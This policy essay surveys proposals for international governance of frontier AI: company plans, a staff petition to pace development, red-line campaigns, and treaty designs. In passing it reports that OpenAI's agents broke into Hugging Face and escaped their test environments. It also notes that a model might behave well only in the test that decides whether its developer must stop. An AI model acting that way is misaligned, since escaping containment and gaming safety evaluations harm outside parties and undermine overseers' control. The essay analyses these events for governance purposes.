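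A small deal can still lead to a larger one. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Within two months they and Britain signed a partial ban on nuclear tests, which more than a hundred other states later joined. In 1967 the two superpowers submitted identical drafts of what became the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They wanted other countries to join because they wanted fewer nuclear powers. The United States does not currently want a wider AI treaty, so the precedent shows only that one could follow if US policy changed.

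For now the arrangement cannot replace a wider body, because American and Chinese AI agents can do damage anywhere and the September text gives other countries, such as Barbados and Australia, no right to a warning. But if American and Chinese experts agreed on a definition of a serious incident and published it, the signatories of the Paris Declaration could adopt it for their own reports, and an American company would find it harder to call the definition foreign interference. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

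## What AI companies have proposed and opposed

The US government rejects global governance of AI, but the heads of leading American AI companies have asked for some form of it since 2023. Their proposals have changed most on whether China should take part and whether a new body could make a company slow down.

### OpenAI

In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever made the company's most demanding proposal. They wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI projects above a certain level of capability or computing power. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they released their models. They added that governments might also merge the leading projects into one or cap the yearly growth of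 frontier capabilities.

Companies would first voluntarily adopt parts of what the agency might later require, and individual countries would then put those parts into law. Smaller models would need no licences or audits. Altman and his co-founders did not want to stop the technology altogether. They thought doing so would take "something like a global surveillance regime" and might still fail.

By 2026 OpenAI was placing more emphasis on American leadership. In May, hours before Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the United States could lead a global body with China as a member. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that he still compared the body to the International Atomic Energy Agency. He suggested creating it by linking the American government's AI testing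 centre with other countries' safety institutes.

*Built for broad benefit*, a post of 8 June by Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, again proposed stronger powers (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). They wanted an international organisation that would make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed". They didn't specify which countries would belong or who would decide when to slow development. In the same post, they listed an automated AI researcher among OpenAI's main goals and expected AI to do a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. For the organisation to be operating by then, it would have to be set up in less than two years.

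Altman's next version, in the Financial Times on 1 July, was a US-led forum that would set standards, analyse risks and, as a reward, make the technology available to countries and companies that followed the rules. A government that ignored the standards could presumably lose access to the best models. Altman thought the forum could also govern the laboratories, but SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) calls enforcement the open question.

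| Date | Who would take part | What the body could do |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Every project above a threshold | Inspect, audit and restrict release |
| May 2026 | A US-led group including China | Set safety standards, perhaps through linked institutes |
| 8 June 2026 | Not specified | Coordinate leading projects and make a slowdown possible |
| 1 July 2026 | A US-led group of countries and companies that follow the rules | Set standards, analyse risks and give members access |

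In September Altman called for a compact between the US and Chinese governments (Gonzalez, *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown*, 2026). Pachocki had just published an essay asking laboratories to slow down voluntarily. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown* (2026) reports that he wanted such slowdowns to become "commonplace" until the industry had safety standards. OpenAI's recent plans would be easier to start than its 2023 plan but are much less clear about who could enter a laboratory or hold back a release.

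### Anthropic

Anthropic came to the idea of a slowdown later. In January 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that stopping or even substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable". He argued that authoritarian countries would carry on and that nobody had a meaningful way to enforce an agreement.

Five months later, on 4 June, two of his colleagues, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, published *When AI Builds Itself*. They warned that AI systems might soon design and train their successors with little human help. As evidence, they reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase and that engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Research does not necessarily speed up as much as code output, and critics quoted in Scientific American doubted the warning (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start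 improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). Favaro and Clark concluded that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development.

The June proposal made a pause conditional on the agreement of several well-resourced laboratories at or near the frontier, in more than one country. An article on the Council on Foreign Relations website called this an extremely complex form of arms control. Anthropic promised that its research institute would help build the systems needed for a credible pause and bring policymakers and researchers together to discuss verification (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In January, Amodei had objected to a slowdown partly because nobody could enforce it, so the June proposal is less of a reversal than it first appears.

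Amodei gives a far more detailed plan for the United States in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from the same month. The plan takes the Federal Aviation Administration as a model. A qualified outside organisation would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse its release.

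Amodei asked for less at the UN Security Council in September. According to Xinhua, he proposed three areas for cooperation:

1. Countries would make narrow agreements that all of them could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.
2. They would build evaluation and verification systems, so that states could assess frontier models and check one another's promises.
3. They would adopt common tests for misuse and loss of control, and notify each other of AI incidents that affect global security.

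Dario Amodei wanted to start with narrow agreements, according to *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). A ban on AI-made biological weapons would be easy to support because a 1972 convention already forbids states to develop such weapons by any method. But the convention has no inspectors, so a new ban would add little without the verification Amodei also proposed.

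Governments would also need a way to measure AI progress before they could set its pace. Training compute alone would be a poor measure, for the reasons Anthropic's Jared Kaplan gave in December.

### Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, told the Guardian in October 2023 that he would start with something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, then add a research centre for AI safety modelled on CERN, and perhaps one day an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency to audit AI systems. Members of his company had helped write Ho and colleagues' comparison of similar institutions that summer. In a comment on the staff statement of July 2026, the Google researcher Stephanie Chan named Hassabis among the industry leaders who had publicly supported having the ability to slow down.

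Microsoft has focused on national rules. In May 2023 its president, Brad Smith, proposed that governments license the most capable models and the data centres that run them. Microsoft sells computing power to other AI developers, so data centre licences would affect one of its main businesses. Its case studies on international governance put more emphasis on the functions needed than on any one institutional model.

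### The lunch at Évian

On 17 June 2026, the G7's leaders and several guests held a closed lunch with AI executives at Évian-les-Bains, in France. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis attended, along with the heads of European and Canadian developers such as Mistral and Cohere. Days earlier, the US government had cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's newest models, which gave the other governments a new reason to worry about depending on American suppliers.

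Altman called for an international forum that would set accepted testing standards, provide impartial analysis and help countries cooperate. Lehane said afterwards that countries and companies had begun "coalescing" around a forum for democratic countries. He hoped its standards would help those countries keep access to frontier models, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). This account of the proposal's reception comes from OpenAI, which made the proposal, and few other attendees have spoken publicly.

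An OpenAI official said that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the forum with the Financial Stability Board, which he used to chair. The board coordinates financial regulators but cannot force them to act. Its members include China, which makes it an awkward model for a group of democracies.

According to an unnamed CNBC source cited in PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026), Amodei proposed that countries cooperate on access to frontier models and on trade in chips and critical components, with China excluded. He also wanted the countries to work together against AI-assisted hacking and bioterrorism. PYMNTS attributes the exclusion of China to the technology leaders as a group, but the source's claim concerns Amodei, and OpenAI had suggested Chinese membership five weeks earlier.

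The reported position is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement, thirteen days earlier, that a pause would need laboratories in several countries to take part. Amodei could answer that these are separate matters. During the Cold War, the United States denied the Soviet Union advanced technology while signing arms control treaties with it. Still, a coalition that begins by excluding China gives Beijing little reason to accept limits it writes later.

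The plan also differs from the worldwide coordination that Guterres and Yoshua Bengio support. Kenya, for example, can help shape a common standard at the UN. In a US-led forum that rewards compliance, it might get good models sooner but have to follow rules that richer countries had already agreed on. SiliconANGLE reports that analysts writing for the Brookings Institution advised the G7 to accept the companies' help with standards only if the resulting standards were enforceable.

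### The staff statement of July 2026

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, employees of several competing laboratories published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. They added that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI development.

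The signatories wanted governments to have tools ready for verifying a pause before they needed them, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. If three laboratories agreed to halt large training runs for two months, each would want proof that the others were not secretly using their chips to train a new model.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list of signatories made on the first day, with 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By August the total had reached 1,324, according to the software developer Willison. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) reports that Microsoft employees had also signed.

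The signatories were a small minority of their companies' staff. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reproduces a rough count based on LinkedIn figures: 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's. But they included Amodei, Pachocki, Kaplan and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, all of whom know a great deal about what their companies are building.

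The statement was also closer to company policy than most employee petitions are. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the effort, according to The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*.

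Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Some individual comments were much stronger, such as that of Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, thought the statement played down the danger, because a phrase such as "emerging risks" could mean either a hacking incident or the end of civilisation. thezvi agreed that the wording was ambiguous but thought it worthwhile because more people could sign. The vagueness also made the statement less useful in Washington, since it named no agency, budget or deadline that an official could accept or refuse. Josh Gottheimer, a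 Democratic congressman, backed it in August and also demanded "clear, mandatory rules of the road", according to his office's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026).

### The opponents

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, is the industry's best-known opponent of a slowdown. At a San Francisco conference in September where Amodei repeated his call for slower development, Huang advised, "Run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). In Paris a year earlier, he had criticised Amodei and argued that the way to make AI safe is to develop it in the open, where others can examine it.

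Huang has an interest in the matter because AI developers are Nvidia's largest customers, and a long pause would probably reduce their orders. His point about openness still deserves an answer. Outsiders learned about the July break-in partly because Hugging Face detected it, which supports his case for scrutiny but doesn't support going faster.

In a July 2024 letter, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued for openly releasing models, saying that this spreads power among more people and that the models become safer as more people test them. He also thought that closing American models would not keep them from China, which could steal them. The letter was not about an international agency, but such an agency would find openly released models hard to control. Zhao and dozens of other Meta employees signed the July statement, so not all of Zuckerberg's staff share his confidence.

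Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few companies or countries and everyone else. His company had just been the victim of an AI agent, and he wanted developers to share full records of what their agents had done. He also warned against letting science-fiction fears drive decisions.

Another objection to slowing AI development is that it could hurt many people's savings, since Axios estimates that about 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI. American laboratories also share the Trump administration's fear of losing the lead to China, but that is mainly a reason for the United States not to slow down alone.

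### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors or the public. In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture by spreading fear. The accusation is plausible in principle because a large laboratory can afford testers and lawyers, while a start-up may not be able to.

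Critics can point to Anthropic's attitude to open models, which compete with its paid ones. Shortly before the staff statement, other companies signed a letter defending open models, but Anthropic did not. Willison reports that Amodei responded by calling for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on another model's answers. Such a crackdown would protect Anthropic's business whether or not it made anyone safer. Anthropic also said that it had never asked for a ban on open models.

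The evidence against OpenAI suggests that it has tried to avoid rules more than to write strict ones. In March 2025 it asked the Trump administration to protect it from state AI laws and warned that China would otherwise take the lead (Fortune, 2025). Nathan Calvin of Encode later accused OpenAI of using intimidation to weaken California's transparency law, SB 53 (Fortune, 2026). By June 2026 its position had softened. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) treats California's law and two similar ones as a foundation for federal rules.

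In a statement replying to Sacks, Amodei said Anthropic would "stand up for the policies we believe are right" and pointed out that the California law it supported exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. OpenAI's 2023 plan also exempted developers below a threshold. These exemptions protect most start-ups, but only until they grow large enough to challenge the leaders. Amodei's testing plan is a better sign of good faith, because it would let the government block Anthropic's own models.

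Another suspicion is that the warnings were publicity for a sale of shares, and saying that a product may soon build its own successor does advertise it. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially to go public, at a valuation close to $1 trillion, only days before it called for the option of a pause.

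The timing proves little. OpenAI asked for an international authority three years before either company's expected stock market debut, and investors would not normally welcome a pause in work they were paying for. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* suggests the opposite motive, that companies about to answer to shareholders may want somebody else to decide when to slow down.

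### Words and conduct

At the Security Council, Amodei promised to slow down "as much as necessary", and Altman said OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that both companies had released new models in the week before the meeting, soon after their latest calls to pace frontier AI development. Those releases do not break a promise to slow down when necessary, but nobody outside the companies decides when slowing down is necessary. OpenAI paused some training after the July break-in, on terms it set itself.

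Altman also told the Council that OpenAI was not in a race that prevented it from slowing down. The July statement, which OpenAI endorsed, cited competitive pressure as the reason an international effort was needed. If Altman is right, OpenAI could do more alone than the statement implied.

Political spending is similarly divided. Brockman, now OpenAI's president, used his own money to help fund Leading the Future, a campaign group that started in 2025 with more than $100 million from several backers. The group opposes strict state AI laws, although OpenAI said it eventually wanted rules of that kind. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

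The companies have also chosen different texts to sign:

| Company | Seoul safety commitments, 2024 | Paris Declaration, November 2026 | White House auditor pledge, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Not among the six companies |
| Nvidia | Joined later | No | Yes |

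All three texts are voluntary, so a signature is weak evidence that a company would accept an inspector. Google, Meta and Nvidia accepted outside auditors when the White House asked but did not join the French-led agreement. This suggests they care who is asking as well as what the text requires.

Anthropic and OpenAI, which have the most consistent record of signing, could test their own proposals without waiting for a treaty. Each could give safety institutes in several countries the same access to a new model before release, let them publish their findings, and agree in advance to delay the release if the institutes found a serious danger. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, made a similar request when he signed the July statement, asking laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the US government got involved.

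## Moving fast or step by step

Schulman wanted laboratories to design ways to coordinate before they needed them. People who plan international institutions disagree about whether governments should do the same. Some want a strong body for AI as soon as possible, even though nobody can say exactly what it will face. Others would begin with small agreements and add powers as states learn what works. Both groups might be happy with the same agency in ten years, but they disagree about whether it would be worse to found an institution too late to prevent the damage or to found one on a wrong idea of the problem.

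### The Collingridge dilemma

Wendell Wallach argued for starting early with modest measures because a technology is easiest to change when people know least about its harms, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma.

American companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous, but it took decades to gather convincing evidence that exhaust fumes harmed children, and by then carmakers had designed their engines around the additive. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

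David Collingridge, who set out the dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), expected governments to make mistakes. He advised them to choose measures they could correct quickly and cheaply, and to keep looking for signs of error, rather than always to act early. A duty to report AI incidents fits this advice because a parliament can repeal it if it proves useless, whereas a treaty that fixes a number and needs every member's consent to change it is harder to correct. But developers also make irreversible decisions, such as releasing an open model, which nobody can recall after people have downloaded it. The argument for acting early is therefore strongest when a developer is about to do something irreversible and the rule against it would be easy to repeal.

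### The case for speed

Simon Chesterman and Wendy Hall were involved in the UN's High-Level Advisory Body, which decided in 2024 not to recommend an AI agency. By July 2026 they had proposed one, in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026). The agency would collect evidence, support common tests and incident reports, and help governments to regulate, but would not license every model. They argued that safeguards usually cost less than repairs after a disaster. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in about two weeks after the article appeared.

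An agency needs time to hire staff, agree on definitions and get to know the companies it deals with, so an emergency is a bad time to start one. Gradualists can reply that only a crisis makes governments willing to pay for an institution. The G20 founded the Financial Stability Board in April 2009, less than seven months after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. But it did this by enlarging the Financial Stability Forum, which had existed since 1999 and already had members and a secretariat. This suggests that a modest body founded in quiet times can help governments move quickly later.

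Supporters of moving fast also fear that AI's abilities will increase suddenly, before anyone can respond. In 2025 the organisers of a campaign for international limits cited forecasts that AI systems could copy themselves and spread across the internet as early as late 2025, with a median estimate of 2027. Governments had no agreed procedure for that, or for the different case of the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

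Competition may also make agreement harder over time. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) noted that rules for a new technology are hard to negotiate when a few states have much more at stake than the rest, or when companies know far more than governments. Both conditions already applied to AI, and while diplomats talk, the leading developers can make their own practices the norm. But the United States and China agreed on an incident channel in September 2026, when their rivalry over AI was intense.

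### The red lines deadline

The Global Call for AI Red Lines is the campaign with the clearest deadline. Its organisers are CeSIA, the French safety group; The Future Society, a non-profit that advises governments on AI; and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which Stuart Russell founded. Maria Ressa announced it at the UN on 22 September 2025. The signatories urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

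A red line is a ban on something too dangerous to allow in any circumstances. It can cover uses of AI, such as letting it decide on a nuclear launch, or the kinds of systems developers build, such as ones that copy themselves without human permission. The organisers offer such examples without endorsing any, and expect scientists and diplomats to work out the definitions.

Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) listed more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations as signatories at the launch. The totals have since passed 300 people and 90 organisations. The signatories include Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, 11 former heads of state and ministers, and the Chinese developer Z.ai, formerly Zhipu. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta did not sign as companies.

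The organisers also suggested steps towards the deadline. The table compares them with events up to 5 December 2026.

| Suggested step | What happened |
|---|---|
| A coalition of willing countries promotes red lines in the G7, G20 and BRICS | Twenty countries and the European Commission signed the Call for Control, which mentions capability thresholds but sets none |
| The UN Panel publishes a brief on red lines that others can verify | It published briefs on AI agents and on alternatives to frontier models |
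| States endorse the first red lines at the New Delhi summit | They endorsed voluntary principles |
| The Global Dialogue lists red lines in an outcome document | The co-chairs' summary has four points of agreement, none of them a ban |
| A General Assembly resolution invites treaty talks, or a group of ministers launches them | Neither has happened |

With less than four weeks left, governments will not meet the call's demand, and they have not met the easier target in the last row either. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reports that the General Assembly is due to consider a Russian draft on AI in December, after the committee vote of 79 to 57. But EconoTimes describes the draft as affirming the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI, which falls far short of opening talks on a list of bans.

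Governments made more progress on autonomous weapons, one of the campaign's subjects. On 21 November they agreed in Geneva to start developing international rules, as The Science Diplomat reports in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). The campaign deserves little credit, since the agreement followed 13 years of discussion. The American and Chinese promises to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches and major military action also resemble red lines, but neither includes a way to check compliance.

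The 15-month deadline had a precedent in Lloyd Axworthy's campaign against landmines, which took 14 months from his invitation to the signing of the treaty. But Axworthy was a foreign minister with his government's support, and his ban covered an object that inspectors can recognise. No government took charge of drafting the AI red lines. The AI campaign held six workshops in five countries and reports that the same six areas of risk came up "independently" at each. People who attend workshops on red lines probably share many worries, so this is weak evidence of agreement among governments.

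### The Elders' declaration

The Elders, a group of former leaders that Nelson Mandela founded, made an equally urgent appeal on 27 March 2026 but set no deadline. Sixteen people, including the former presidents Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia and Mary Robinson of Ireland, signed the appeal, *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026). They rejected three common excuses for inaction: that the technology moves too fast, that companies will regulate themselves, and that competition between states matters more than public safety.

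The signatories named peace and security, human rights and the environment as the most urgent subjects. They wanted a more inclusive global dialogue, with an essential role for the UN, but did not ask for an agency or a treaty. A government could agree with them without doing anything new. The Elders acknowledge support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation for their work on AI.

Bengio and Ressa signed both appeals and co-chair the UN Panel, whose mandate forbids it to prescribe policy. They serve in a personal capacity and may say what they like outside the Panel. Still, a government that dislikes one of the Panel's findings can cite their campaigning as a reason to ignore it.

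### The case for going step by step

The Advisory Body's terms of reference required it to consider an international AI agency. In its final report, which the United Nations published in September 2024, it did "not currently recommend" one, because its members had concentrated on near-term risks and opportunities and thought a large new institution would be difficult to build. They thought a network of lighter bodies could start sooner.

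They also doubted that any existing agency was a good model. They shared the usual objections to the nuclear comparison, and added that nuclear weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide, whereas they expected AI weapons to be neither. Civil aviation is easy to separate from military aviation, but the same general-purpose AI model can serve a bank or an army.

The advisers knew that this caution was risky, and warned that if states waited for a threat to appear, "any response will come too late". To avoid a surprise, they wanted the scientific panel to keep watch and the policy dialogue to share information about incidents. UN members then accepted the slower route and created the Panel and the Dialogue, but left one of these precautions, incident sharing, off the Dialogue's list of subjects.

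Early rules can also preserve early mistakes. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) collected the compute thresholds that different proposals would use to decide which models need regulation. They ranged from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. On the 1,000-chip site described earlier, a developer would reach the lowest threshold in about 42 minutes and the highest in about nine and a half months. If governments had put one of these numbers into a treaty in 2023, they could easily have chosen one that covered student projects or one that soon missed important models.

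Britain prefers to agree on principles before it legislates. In 2023 its government gave regulators five non-binding principles for AI, and expected to introduce a legal duty to consider them once a trial period had ended. Andy Burnham's plan to reach an international agreement before passing a dedicated British AI law follows the same order and gives officials time to learn. But more than three years after the principles appeared, Britain still has no such law, and a government can keep using the need to learn as a reason to delay.

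Gradualists also worry that hurried talks produce weak institutions. If every state must agree on a new body at once, negotiators may get agreement by removing its powers, and governments can then point to the body as proof that they acted. Smaller agreements let states see whether their partners keep promises before they commit to more. Nabil's *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* proposes updating the UN's existing bodies instead of creating a new agency, because AI raises such different problems in different fields. That would work for medical devices, which already have regulators, but it leaves open which body would deal with an AI agent that escapes from a test.

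### One central body or several

Cihon and colleagues used the history of trade and environmental treaties to ask whether AI needs a central institution. They found that a powerful one can bring order to a whole field. The World Trade Organization has so much authority that environmental negotiators avoid trade measures that might conflict with its rules. Environmental law has no comparable institution, and its treaties sometimes work against each other. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged manufacturers to switch to chemicals called HFCs, which turned out to be potent greenhouse gases. Governments took decades to correct this.

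A central body would probably start more slowly. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26%. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 members took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38%. The later talks also covered services and intellectual property, so the larger membership explains only part of the delay.

Whether a central body would adapt better than separate institutions depends on its design. Its rules can be hard to change, and lobbyists have only one institution to target. But when institutions are separate, only rich states and companies can afford to attend every meeting. Cihon and colleagues called a badly designed central body "a fate worse than fragmentation" and feared that the public failure of a flagship AI institution could discredit better proposals for years.

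They also described a trade-off between wide membership and strong rules. Negotiators weakened the legal duties in the 2015 Paris climate agreement so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval, and the United States later left anyway. An AI body might also have to choose between strict rules and American membership. Clauses that end a rule after a fixed time, or let members add new parts later, would make a central body easier to fix.

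In 2020 Cihon and colleagues did not choose a side, but advised watching whether the separate institutions contradict each other, coordinate and fill gaps. Six years later the results are mixed. The main texts on frontier AI seldom conflict, and Britain and Norway have agreed to look for ways to connect their initiatives. In October the Center on International Cooperation saw governance moving on three levels at once, through coalitions, the US-China arrangement and the UN, where the other efforts "might eventually meet".

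No international body had a duty to investigate the Hugging Face incident or the power to require OpenAI to change how it ran its tests, and this remains the largest gap. Within about two months of OpenAI's disclosure, the UN Panel had assessed the incident, 20 countries had signed the Call for Control and the Security Council had met, so a single new agency might not have reacted any faster.

### How long institutions have taken

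The table shows the time from a formal proposal to a working institution or a rule in force. For the UN Panel, that period starts on 19 September 2024, when the Advisory Body released its recommendations (United Nations, 2024).

| Institution or agreement | Proposal | Start of work or legal force | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | President Eisenhower's speech to the UN, December 1953 | Founding statute in force, July 1957 | 3 years 7 months |
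| IPCC | Request by the World Meteorological Organization's congress, May 1987 | First session, November 1988 | 1 year 6 months |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer | UN Environment Programme's decision to begin talks, May 1981 | In force, September 1988 | 7 years 4 months |
| Montreal Protocol | Request at the Vienna conference, March 1985 | In force, January 1989 | 3 years 9 months |
| Rules on autonomous weapons | States' decision to hold UN talks, November 2013 | None yet; experts have two more years to draft a text | 13 years so far |
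| UN Panel | Advisory Body's report, September 2024 | First meeting, March 2026 | 1 year 6 months |

The two scientific panels were the quickest, at 18 months each. They give advice, so a state loses little by letting them exist. The institutions and agreements that limit what states or companies may do took longer. Even the IAEA's time makes it look faster than it was, because the agency did not adopt its first system of inspections until 1961.

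The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons work by consensus, which lets a few military powers hold back everyone else. The delay is not due to a lack of support. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports far more support than most AI initiatives have had.

AI companies release new models much faster than governments set up institutions. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, with several important models in between. In 2026 it released new models in September and in November, when it published *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. At that pace, a body that took as long to set up as the IAEA would start work about 20 releases after it was proposed.

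Release dates are a poor measure of progress, since a company can call a small improvement a new model. The UN Panel's figure for software tasks is more useful. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, it grows 6- to 23-fold in the 18 months the Panel took to start, and about 70- to 1,700-fold in the three years and seven months the IAEA took. The last figure is not a forecast, because the trend could slow or speed up long before then. But the possibility of such growth is a reason for founders to avoid writing the abilities of today's models into an institution's mandate.

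An institution that takes longer to build than an AI model may still be useful. Aviation authorities don't need a new founding treaty for every aircraft. Once a body exists, the speed that matters is how quickly it can revise its tests and rules. The UN Panel produced its September brief in about two months.

The times also depend on which starting dates are chosen. The UN Panel's time would be more than seven years instead of 18 months if it were counted from December 2018, when Canada and France proposed a panel on AI. Counting from 1946, when the UN set up an atomic energy commission, would add almost eight years to the IAEA's time. The table also leaves out most failed proposals, which makes success look more common than it is.

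### Framework agreements with later protocols

A framework convention lets states start early and settle the details later. They first agree on aims, institutions and a way to make further rules, then negotiate specific duties in separate agreements called protocols. Villalobos and Maas recommend this design for AI in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (2024). To keep the framework from staying vague, they would list the planned protocols at the outset, set dates for negotiating them, and decide early how to verify compliance. Scholefield and colleagues would also offer members market access and a share of AI's benefits.

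The ozone agreements show how governments can start with a general convention and add binding limits later. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 required no cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments already had a convention and a plan for a protocol, and they agreed on the first cuts in Montreal in September 1987. The protocol also lets members tighten limits on chemicals it already covers by a special majority vote, without asking every parliament to ratify the change. An AI protocol with the same rule could adjust a compute threshold every year.

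Climate change is a less encouraging precedent. States agreed on a framework convention in 1992, but its Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force, and the United States never joined it. Ozone was an easier problem because a few companies made the chemicals and could sell substitutes. Frontier AI also has few producers, but they have no safer product that would earn them as much.

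Cass-Beggs and colleagues (2024) propose to save time by negotiating the most urgent protocols alongside the framework convention. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* sets out three shared aims: spreading AI's benefits, reducing its global risks, and making legitimate decisions about its future. One planned protocol, on public safety and security, would allow only a joint international laboratory to develop systems above a certain level of risk, and would bar everyone from developing systems above a higher level until adequate safeguards existed.

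The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is already a framework of this sort. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but leaves out national security, so states would have to expand it a great deal to cover control of frontier models.

### Conditional treaties

A conditional treaty goes further by settling in advance what states will do if AI becomes more dangerous. Sceptics can sign it because the strictest duties may never apply. Those who expect danger can sign it because nobody would need to negotiate the response in a crisis. Scholefield and colleagues' version would work as follows:

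1. The national safety institutes set a compute threshold and keep revising it.
2. A developer that trains a model above the threshold must accept audits of the model, its computer security and its management of risk.
3. The institutes test the model at intervals during training, with access to its inner workings.
4. If they conclude that the risk is unacceptable, the developer's government must make it pause.

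The audits would begin as soon as the treaty took effect, but the pause would depend on what they found. The rules would ideally cover military models too. Scholefield and colleagues accept that the treaty needs both the United States and China, and concede that nobody yet knows how to make tests of AI fully reliable. A model might behave well in the test that decides whether its developer must stop. Inspectors could also disagree about whether an alarming finding was "unacceptable".

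### Would states honour a trigger?

The Advisory Body's report includes an informal list, made by its members in 2024, of developments that might justify a formal process to create an agency. These included the prospect of AI systems that people cannot control or contain, systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, and signs of "superintelligence".

The first condition has arguably been met. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments in 2026, and the UN Panel found no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. The second has not clearly been met, because investigators traced the agents to OpenAI. There is no agreed test for the third. States have not begun a formal process to found an agency. They were not obliged to, because the list was only advice. Nobody was responsible for deciding when a condition was met, so each government could wait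 for clearer evidence.

Governments have also backed away from triggers with exact numbers. Members of the euro agreed to keep their budget deficits below 3% of national income and to accept a procedure that could end in fines if they didn't. When Germany and France exceeded the limit, the other finance ministers voted in November 2003 to suspend the procedure against them. The limit was clear and the deficits were public, but the ministers still had to vote to act against two of the most powerful members. The United States and China would be in a similar position under an AI treaty.

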